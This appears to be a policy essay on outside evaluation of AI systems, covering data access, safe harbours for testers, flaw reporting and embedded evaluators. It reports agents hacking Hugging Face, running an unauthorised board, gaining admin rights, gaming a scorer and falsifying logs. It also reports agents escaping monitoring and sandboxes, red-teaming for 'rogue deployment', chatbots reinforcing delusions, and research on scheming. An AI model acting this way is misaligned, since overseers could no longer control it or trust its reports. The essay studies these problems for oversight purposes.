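The choice of measure can matter even more than the sample. OpenAI found that people were using ChatGPT as a therapist or friend in about 2% of messages, and called the share fairly small. Gizmodo noted that other researchers, such as those at the non-profit Common Sense Media, seemed to think this use was far more common. Both could be right, because a small share of messages can come from a large share of people. If 100 people each send 100 messages, and half of these people each send four about their feelings, those make up 2% of messages but come from 50% of people. For a study of emotional dependence, the number of people and how heavily each one relies on the chatbot would matter much more than the share of messages.

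These studies are good evidence about broad trends, which the companies have little reason to falsify, and they cover far more people than any outside researcher could recruit. They are much weaker evidence that a product is safe, because the company chooses which harms to count.

### Secure research environments

A company can also let outsiders choose the questions while it keeps the data. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot in which Anthropic did this with independent research groups, including one at Stanford. Approved analyses run on Anthropic's systems, and the researchers receive categories, counts, proportions and descriptions of groups of similar conversations, but never the conversations themselves. Anthropic withholds results based on too few conversations or users, and its staff review every description for privacy, safety, confidential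 business information and accuracy before releasing it.

When outside researchers choose the questions and the company runs the analysis on its own servers, the researchers can ask about things that a company's own study would have ignored. For simple questions, this may also be more accurate than giving researchers anonymised records, because the company can use the full records, and Zaccour and colleagues found that anonymisation made auditors' estimates worse. But the researchers must trust that the company drew the sample fairly and ran the analysis correctly.

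The minimum group size is a bigger problem for safety research than for economics, because a handful of people in serious danger could be the most important finding. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of 750,000 will contain only about seven or eight cases, and the privacy rules may well remove them. An evaluator looking for rare harms would need a larger sample, or permission for a few vetted people to read the relevant conversations under strict controls.

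### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the closest thing to a legal right of access. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers non-public data for studying systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission designates these services, which generally have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, which would exclude most assurance firms.

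Kalkar and colleagues treat Article 40 as a model for AI. Researchers must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and a company can ask for changes and propose other data instead. The Act also envisages secure "data vaults" for sensitive material. Researchers with access under Article 40 are in a much stronger position than those who depend on an invitation, because the company can dispute the terms but can't simply refuse.

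Article 40's application to chatbots is less clear, since the Act does not mention them. A chatbot that is part of a designated social network or search engine is probably covered. A standalone chatbot would have to count as a platform or search engine, and the Commission would have to designate it. The case for coverage is strongest for chatbots that search the web. It is weaker for private conversations, because the Act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public. An employer's use of a model to screen job applicants seems well outside the article. Explicitly extending the right to AI systems would be simpler than stretching the definition of a search engine.

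### Data donated by users

Users can sometimes get their own records and give them to researchers. In the EU and the UK, Article 15 of the GDPR lets people request the personal data a company holds about them, and Article 20 lets them get some of it in machine-readable form. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) used donated data of this kind, without needing Uber's permission, to study how the company's algorithms set drivers' pay. It analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers.

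The same rights apply to people who use chatbots. Donated conversations would have a major advantage over everything a developer publishes because the developer does not choose them. Researchers could also ask donors what happened after a conversation. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, found that successful donation schemes gave auditors data on whole populations that were critical to understanding how an algorithm behaved.

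People who donate their conversations are unlikely to be typical users. Those with a grievance may be more likely to take part, and donors may delete embarrassing material first. Donated conversations can therefore show that a harm occurs but give only a rough idea of how common it is. Donors usually can't see which filters ran in the background, and their conversations may contain private details about other people. Flaw reports that users send to researchers have much the same limitations.

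### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In August 2026 a frontier developer, OpenAI, gave outsiders an unusually rich set of incident records. The previous month, about 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work on its premises for six days over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

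The team received 1.2 million entries, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files, from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. It also received about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. It spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was likely to miss agents that used the board but did not join the attack. After the team questioned how OpenAI had built the dataset and noted that it was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues say the later visits substantially deepened their understanding, and they expanded and revised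 the report.

With the larger set, the team could calculate rates as well as describe cases. About 58% of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. The second figure better shows how agents behaved when they had the opportunity, and nobody could have calculated it from the attackers' transcripts alone.

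The team concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. It also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, because some agents had learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. All the cases the team noticed were small tests. This is a new problem for anyone who relies on agent logs, since the system under investigation can alter the evidence.

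The researchers checked some of what OpenAI gave them. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated from this that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also tested their reconstructed timeline against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. These checks make it unlikely that OpenAI left out a large part of the board's activity during those days.

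Other things they could not check:

- They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data and rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.
- They could not run experiments on the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They could not rule out that agents had altered the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator powers over the system that held it.
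- They could not read most of the transcripts themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the agents, and it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the investigators could look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all their transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The scope also excluded the agents' use of similar boards since May and their compromise of more of OpenAI's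 own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited the team to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The team says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The team also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

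Some readers on LessWrong harshly criticized *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One called the team far too small and its scope far too narrow, and another said that no other industry would call such a report independent. The complaint about scope is fair, because the investigation excluded the questions that matter most for preventing a repeat. But OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it four times as many transcripts, which is hard to reconcile with some commenters' suggestion that OpenAI was covering things up. Wijk and colleagues' account of what the agents did is probably reliable, and it is considerably better evidence than OpenAI's word alone.

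The investigation was also easier to arrange than most studies of deployment data would be. The logs came from OpenAI's own tests, so the team did not have to read customers' private conversations, and one company held nearly all the relevant records. Embedded evaluators may see similar records of a developer's internal use of its models. An investigation into whether a chatbot had harmed its users would also need their conversations, and probably medical or employment records that no AI company holds.

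## Evaluation without the developer's permission

Outsiders can learn a good deal about an AI product without records from its maker. They can open an account, use the system as a customer would and publish what happened. In 2026 several groups did this to find out how chatbots respond to people in mental distress.

### Tests that anyone can run

The simplest test is a benchmark, which lets outsiders compare companies. An evaluator working with a single developer often can't do this. The Seattle firm Mpathic built benchmarks with clinicians and ran them on six major models. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

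Testers often study long conversations by having an AI model play a user with a particular history and state of mind, who talks to the chatbot for many turns. *SimAI* (2026) used 42 of these simulated users to test models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This is easier to repeat than having psychologists play the parts, and it puts no real patient at risk, but it is uncertain whether the results would hold for real users.

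Jared Moore, who had studied chatbots' responses to suicidal thoughts, decided that simulations weren't enough and began collecting users' chat logs, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*. For a test called DelusionEval, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave models the earlier part of real conversations from people who had reported psychological harm and assessed the models' replies. This is more realistic than inventing a user, but another chatbot wrote half of each conversation, and the model being tested might never have let it go that far.

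Some groups test finished apps. *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) covers five that Common Sense Media examined with a laboratory at Stanford Medicine. One, Earkick, disappeared from Apple's App Store during testing. Common Sense Media rated another, Wysa, an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers after it celebrated eating-disorder behaviours in conversations with test users. That finding is useful even without an estimate of how often this happens, because Wysa has six million users.

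If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can examine it much more thoroughly, because they can run it on their own computers and study its internals. METR needed no help from DeepSeek to test DeepSeek-V3.

Outsiders can also investigate after an incident, but they usually have to find the evidence themselves. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, points out that the public learned how the teenager Adam Raine had used a chatbot before his suicide only because his family looked for the data and then sued. An investigator without a cooperative family or a court order may have little more than screenshots.

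### Transluce's mental health evaluation

In August 2026 Transluce published what it describes as the most expansive independent evaluation of how AI models respond to people in a mental health crisis. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed as difficult edge cases. These users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

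Automated judges then scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user reach another person. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory. Transluce checked the simulated users and the judges in several ways, including human labelling.

Newer models did much better than older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and more often helped users find human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chinese models performed worse overall, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*.

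Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. It might help write a farewell note to relatives, or a story that was apparently about the user's own suicide. Some replies urged the user to seek support but still supplied the material, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). A test that only checked for a helpline number would have passed these replies.

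In October, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on other research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. This is consistent with Transluce's findings, since referrals can become much more common and still be too rare.

Transluce's percentages are better for comparing models than for estimating how many people are harmed. Because so many of the simulated users were edge cases, a model that reinforced delusions in 36% of these conversations would presumably do so far less often in ordinary use. The sample is also small for measuring rare failures. If Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each variant had about 650, or roughly four with each simulated user. Even if none of the 650 contained a failure, the true failure rate for such users could be nearly 0.5%. Repeated conversations with the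 same simulated user also provide less information than conversations with new ones.

Transluce supplemented public access with help from developers. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent it anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it privileged access, under signed agreements, so that it could compare their consumer apps with the APIs that evaluators usually test. The apps were not generally safer than the APIs, apart from showing banners that pointed to sources of help. Transluce could not run this comparison for older models such as GPT-4o, which the apps no longer offer.

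An uninvited group with enough money could have run most of the other tests. Transluce published much more than most invited evaluators can: its agreement template, the simulated users, the scoring rules and more than 50,000 transcripts. Critics can therefore rescore the conversations.

### Legal risks for uninvited testers

The terms of service that a tester accepts when opening an account often forbid attempts to get round safeguards or produce harmful material, which a safety tester may need to do. According to Goldman's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*, such terms often barred this research in 2024 at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney.

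The most immediate risk is an account ban, which can end a study halfway through. The company's monitoring system detects hundreds of dangerous prompts from one account and may not be able to distinguish a researcher from a criminal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws.

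The company could also sue for breach of contract, or accuse the tester of breaking computer-misuse law. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren* (2021) the Supreme Court read part of the Act narrowly, which makes it harder to treat a mere breach of terms as a crime. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). A study of whether a chatbot encourages delusions, for instance, may not count as security research.

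Copyright law poses two further risks. American law forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, and a company might argue that its safeguards count as such locks. A tester may also produce infringing material while checking whether a model copies its training data. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) gives the example of the image generator Midjourney, whose terms warned that if a user's knowing infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

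The same paper acknowledges that OpenAI, for one, often enforced its usage policy laxly. Most testers will probably never face a lawsuit, but the rules can still discourage cautious people, especially those without access to a university's lawyers.

### The safe harbour proposal of 2024

In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later few had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, and 23 researchers and others set out the idea in the paper that quotes Midjourney's terms.

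The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes a proposal with two parts. Under the legal safe harbour, companies would agree not to take legal action against good-faith researchers for certain kinds of work. Under the technical safe harbour, they would agree not to penalise the researchers' accounts. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is little use to someone who has lost access to the model. The protection would apply even if the research embarrassed the company.

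"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (Longpre et al., 2024) examined seven developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for good-faith research. Companies have since moved some way towards the paper's proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, take no legal action, waive some restrictive terms and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. It covers only systems that the companies own or control. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers, but doesn't name any AI developer as having adopted the safe harbour.

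Developers' own programmes usually require permission or impose conditions. OpenAI chooses the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work. Researchers accepted into Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is open to security researchers acting in good faith, but CyberScoop notes that it defines good faith as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. It is unclear whether someone studying how Claude talks to lonely teenagers would qualify.

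Legislators have shown interest too, but no legislature appears to have enacted a safe harbour for AI researchers. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators to California. The state's main frontier AI law, SB 53, signed that September, protects whistleblowers inside companies but not uninvited researchers outside them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers many newer state and federal plans. A law that only requires invited assessments would not provide a safe harbour.

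### Could a safe harbour protect bad actors?

A criminal trying to get instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research. The company would then have to leave the account open or risk breaking its promise.

The proposal tries to prevent this by protecting only researchers who protect people's privacy and avoid causing harm. Anthropic's existing policy for security researchers is stricter. They may do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, may not remove or delete data, and may not tell anyone else about a flaw without notice from Anthropic. A safe harbour binds only the company that grants it, so police could still investigate and prosecutors bring charges.

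These conditions work better after a test than during it, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same words and can be told apart only by whether they then report the flaw or use it. For the most dangerous subjects, companies could reasonably require researchers to register in advance, perhaps through a university, but that would be excessive for a study of political bias or bad medical advice.

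Criminals gain little from a safe harbour, which weakens the objection to it. They can already open accounts under false names and replace any they lose. Researchers publish under their own names, so they have more to fear from a ban or a lawsuit. But if a company alone decides what counts as good faith, it can withdraw the protection when a finding embarrasses it. Letting researchers appeal to someone outside the company would help.

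### Reporting a flaw

Even a tester with full legal protection may not know where to send a finding. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's form for security flaws had seven fields, while the form used by MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53. The survey found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

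FLARE-AI is a free, open-source system meant to replace this repetition with a single report. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the person to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal. The answers to the first two questions determine which questions follow.

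The flaw report form has six compulsory fields, and its longest version has 30. The report identifies the affected system, describes the flaw and its likely harms, and can note which company policy it may violate. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know the exact version of the system and whether the person reporting the flaw used a website, an API or another company's product. Without these details, they may be unable to reproduce the problem.

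Reporters can download the finished report and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients they select from dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. Several organisations have agreed to receive reports this way. FLARE-AI doesn't keep central copies, which gives attackers less to steal.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers also tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team fixed. This is evidence that experts can complete the form. The team has not yet tested whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI also can't force companies to fix the flaws reported.

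### Reports from ordinary users

In 2025 Jessica Dai, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Benjamin Recht and Irene Chen proposed "aggregated individual reporting", which means collecting reports from the people who use an AI system and looking for patterns across them. A single report might describe a freak event, but a problem that appears in a thousand reports is probably a recurring one. Users may notice problems that no evaluator thought to test for, and they can take part without technical skill or the company's permission.

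The main difficulty is that people choose whether to report. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice to 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 Swahili speakers. If 5% of the English speakers and 0.5% of the Swahili speakers report it, there will be 50 reports in English and 5 in Swahili. Someone who ignored the difference in reporting rates would conclude that English speakers had suffered ten times as much harm. People who don't realise that anything went wrong won't report at all, and these may include people who are very pleased with a chatbot that has reinforced their delusions.

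Changes in the number of reports over time are somewhat more informative. If reports about one product triple the week after an update, the update is a likely cause, although a newspaper story could have the same effect. An evaluator could try to reproduce the problem on the public system, or survey a random sample of users to estimate how many had it but didn't report it. As with companies' incident counts, calculating a rate would also require usage figures, which the company may not disclose.

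### Compared with invited work

Uninvited evaluators don't depend on the developer's goodwill, so they can choose a question that may embarrass the company, publish without its approval and test its competitors in the same way. Transluce tested models from eight developers and names three that gave it special access, so a company could not stay out of the comparison by declining to cooperate. Invited evaluators rarely have that freedom. For example, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

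Timing is the greatest weakness of testing through public access. Outsiders can't test a closed model until the company releases it, and by then users are already exposed to any dangers it has. Outside testers usually see the model only with its safeguards on. The company can also change the product during a study without telling anyone.

Tests of a public product also can't show how a company trained its model, what it found in its own tests, or whether its staff could stop a dangerous release. Outsiders could not have learned from a public chatbot that OpenAI's agents were using an unauthorised message board. A safe harbour wouldn't have helped, because it protects people who test what they can already access but gives them no right to see anything else.

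Public testing is therefore the better choice for comparing products and finding harms to customers, and evaluators should not need the developer's permission to do it. But even a very good public test comes too late for dangers that arise before release.

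## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, usually in its offices and with access close to an employee's. This lets outsiders examine models and working practices well before a release. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Those inspectors have a legal right to enter, but AI evaluators still need an invitation from the developer.

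### From a three-week trial to a public pledge

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he was told to imagine he was an evil Claude and work out how to launch a "rogue deployment", in which a model runs inside the company without permission and outside the usual controls, without getting caught. He found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

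METR included this three-week test in its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May. 80,000 Hours discusses the report by asking whether a model inside an AI company has the motive, opportunity and means to go rogue. The test was mostly about opportunity. It found gaps that nobody could have found by sending prompts to a model through an API, but it couldn't show that Claude would have a motive to use them. It also covered only some of Anthropic's systems and relied on one person's ideas about what a hostile model would try, so nobody knows how many gaps he missed.

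METR later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI. On its list of updates, METR says that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities. Two companies are a small sample, but the repeated result suggests that a developer's own staff overlook vulnerabilities that outside evaluators can find in under a month.

Between these two exercises, in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on the industry to slow down. Amodei wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (passage quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and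 of the training process. Amodei called this access the key step for making any slowdown verifiable, since companies that promise to slow down need a way to know that their rivals have too. Anthropic committed to providing the access without waiting for other developers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, because a developer could keep it by hiring a firm to test a finished model through an API.

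Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have backed the approach in general terms, according to Charnock and colleagues, and the AI Evaluator Forum cites a supportive statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The only embedding agreements announced so far appear to be those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The open letter of 18 September

Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on minimum conditions for embedding. More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. They set five conditions:

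- Independence: the developer must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings.
- Variety: the developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Transparency: evaluators should disclose their methods, access and terms, and be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers. Any redaction process should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.
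- Protection: evaluators need safeguards against lawsuits and loss of funding if they reach unwelcome conclusions.
- Access: evaluators should see what the company's own highly privileged employees can see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Several signatories lead organisations, such as Transluce, that could win this work, so they have an interest in the practice spreading. But most of the conditions would make the work harder to get, because developers would have to give up control. The signatories also say that embedding should add to, not replace, public transparency and wider access for researchers.

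### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day of the open letter, and said on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November.

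| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | Internal tools and systems, a desk and company equipment |
| Anthropic | Accenture | New models, their alignment and their safeguards | Access comparable to an employee's, with details still to settle |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, and talks with researchers |
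| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

Anthropic gives its outside evaluators broader access than OpenAI does. Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. OpenAI gives each assessor the access it thinks that assessment needs. This can include source code, training data and conversations with engineers, but only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to the announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz. All four of OpenAI's assessors will start with alignment and safeguards during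 training and internal use.

The difference matters most when an evaluator finds something unexpected. An evaluator with an employee's access can look into it the same day, while one with a fixed list of records has to ask the company for more, which reveals what they have noticed. OpenAI does give METR some freedom, because METR can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments within the chosen training run.

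Embedded teams have grown quickly. The March trial at Anthropic took three person-weeks, and the later test of OpenAI's monitoring took six. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has six people for four months, or about 100 person-weeks if all worked full time. Anthropic's chief executive promised an ongoing arrangement, which fits what Charnock and colleagues recommend. They want continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, and would accept periodic reviews only as a stopgap.

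Press coverage of the METR agreement gave different impressions of who controls publication. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stressed that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) stressed that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both are right, and a company that cannot block a conclusion but can remove the evidence for it still has considerable influence over whether readers believe it.

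OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research are more specific. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and the other on tests, internal use and the chances of detecting subversion. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

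The ban on removing findings because they are unfavourable is valuable but will be hard to enforce. An embarrassing finding about a training method is likely to contain confidential details of that method, so OpenAI could cite confidentiality to remove a finding it objected to for being unfavourable. Apollo's right to describe the effect of the cut is probably the better protection.

Payment also varies. METR, as usual, took no payment for its autumn assessment at Anthropic beyond free use of the models. Apollo generally asks for a fair market rate and refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly, although it said when announcing this that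 pooled or government funding would be better.

The Accenture agreement is also the clearest departure from the open letter. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two companies have other significant business together. But Accenture has experience with how businesses use AI, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Few non-profits could invest that much. A large firm with commercial ties could do useful testing for Anthropic, but its reassurances should carry less weight with the public than METR's.

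### The four claims Apollo will test

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) starts from the claims a developer would need to be able to make, whereas most evaluations start from a model and look for something wrong with it. The paper narrows the broad idea of scheming to whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them or their successors. Apollo argues that a developer can safely continue building frontier models only if it can confidently make four claims about subversion.

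OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo assess all four claims. For each claim, the table lists relevant evidence, much of which OpenAI has promised to share, and an example of a finding that would refute it.

| Claim | Evidence in its favour | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, the rules for scoring answers, and records of corrections during training | Tasks on which models repeatedly scored higher by disabling a check |
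| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Results from many versions, including the evaluator's own tests | A repeatable test in which the model undermines its supervision |
| No model attempted subversion during internal use | Logs, monitoring alerts, and an estimate of what the monitors miss | One confirmed attempt |
| The company would detect subversive reasoning | Trials with models known to be subverting their supervision | A model that subverts its supervision while its written reasoning looks innocent |

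The first claim is about what training rewarded, so the company's intentions don't settle it. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI gives some reason for concern, because it found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users or OpenAI's leaders have asked for. A model that mainly aims for a high score isn't necessarily trying to subvert anyone, but it has a reason to interfere with a check that lowers its score.

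The second claim is the easiest to test and probably the least reassuring, because models may recognise tests and behave well in them. Apollo and OpenAI have shown that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects their behaviour. Evaluators should keep running these tests, because a failure would still be informative.

A single case would refute the third claim, but no amount of searching can prove it. Finding no cases is stronger evidence for the claim when the monitors are more likely to catch them. Suppose an evaluator initially estimates a 20% chance that a model attempted subversion during a given month. If the monitors had a 90% chance of catching such activity and found none, the estimate should fall to about 2%. If they had a 30% chance of catching it, the estimate should fall only to about 15%.

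The fourth claim therefore supports the third. If a model can subvert its supervision without writing anything suspicious, monitors that read its reasoning will report nothing whether or not it does so. An evaluator with time for only one of the four claims would do well to choose detection, since a failure there would undermine the reassuring evidence for the others.

Developers may also struggle to make the third claim about models they have already used. Charnock and colleagues cite recent incidents in which internal agents evaded monitoring and escaped from their isolated test environments. Whether this was subversion depends on whether the agents were trying to defeat their developer's control or just finishing a task by any available means. Apollo and OpenAI will need to agree on how to distinguish the two before they look at the logs, or each could classify a troubling case to suit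 itself.

Apollo's method improves considerably on a general inspection by making the developer commit to statements that could turn out to be false and by showing readers which ones nobody has checked. But it covers only the dangers named in the claims, so a company could pass all four and still have poor defences against a thief or a malicious customer. It also doesn't determine what happens after a claim fails. Apollo itself warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions about development.

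### METR's estimate of research speed at Anthropic

The pilot at OpenAI has just begun, so the main result from inside an AI company this autumn is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than safety plans assume.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access nine weeks into the eleven-week period, so most of the work probably took place under earlier terms.

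The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared score growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period | Months of earlier progress made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
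| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising | 24 (16 to 36) |

The confidence interval reflects uncertainty within one method. The second row better shows how fragile the result is, because a figure of 1.1 times would mean hardly any acceleration. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also limits its judgement to well-specified tasks, so it does not address how fast the models are improving at vaguer work.

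Even so, METR told the public more than Anthropic's August risk report had, since the public version of that report put the speedup below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR then made a rougher guess that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that estimate, if the speed has gone from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

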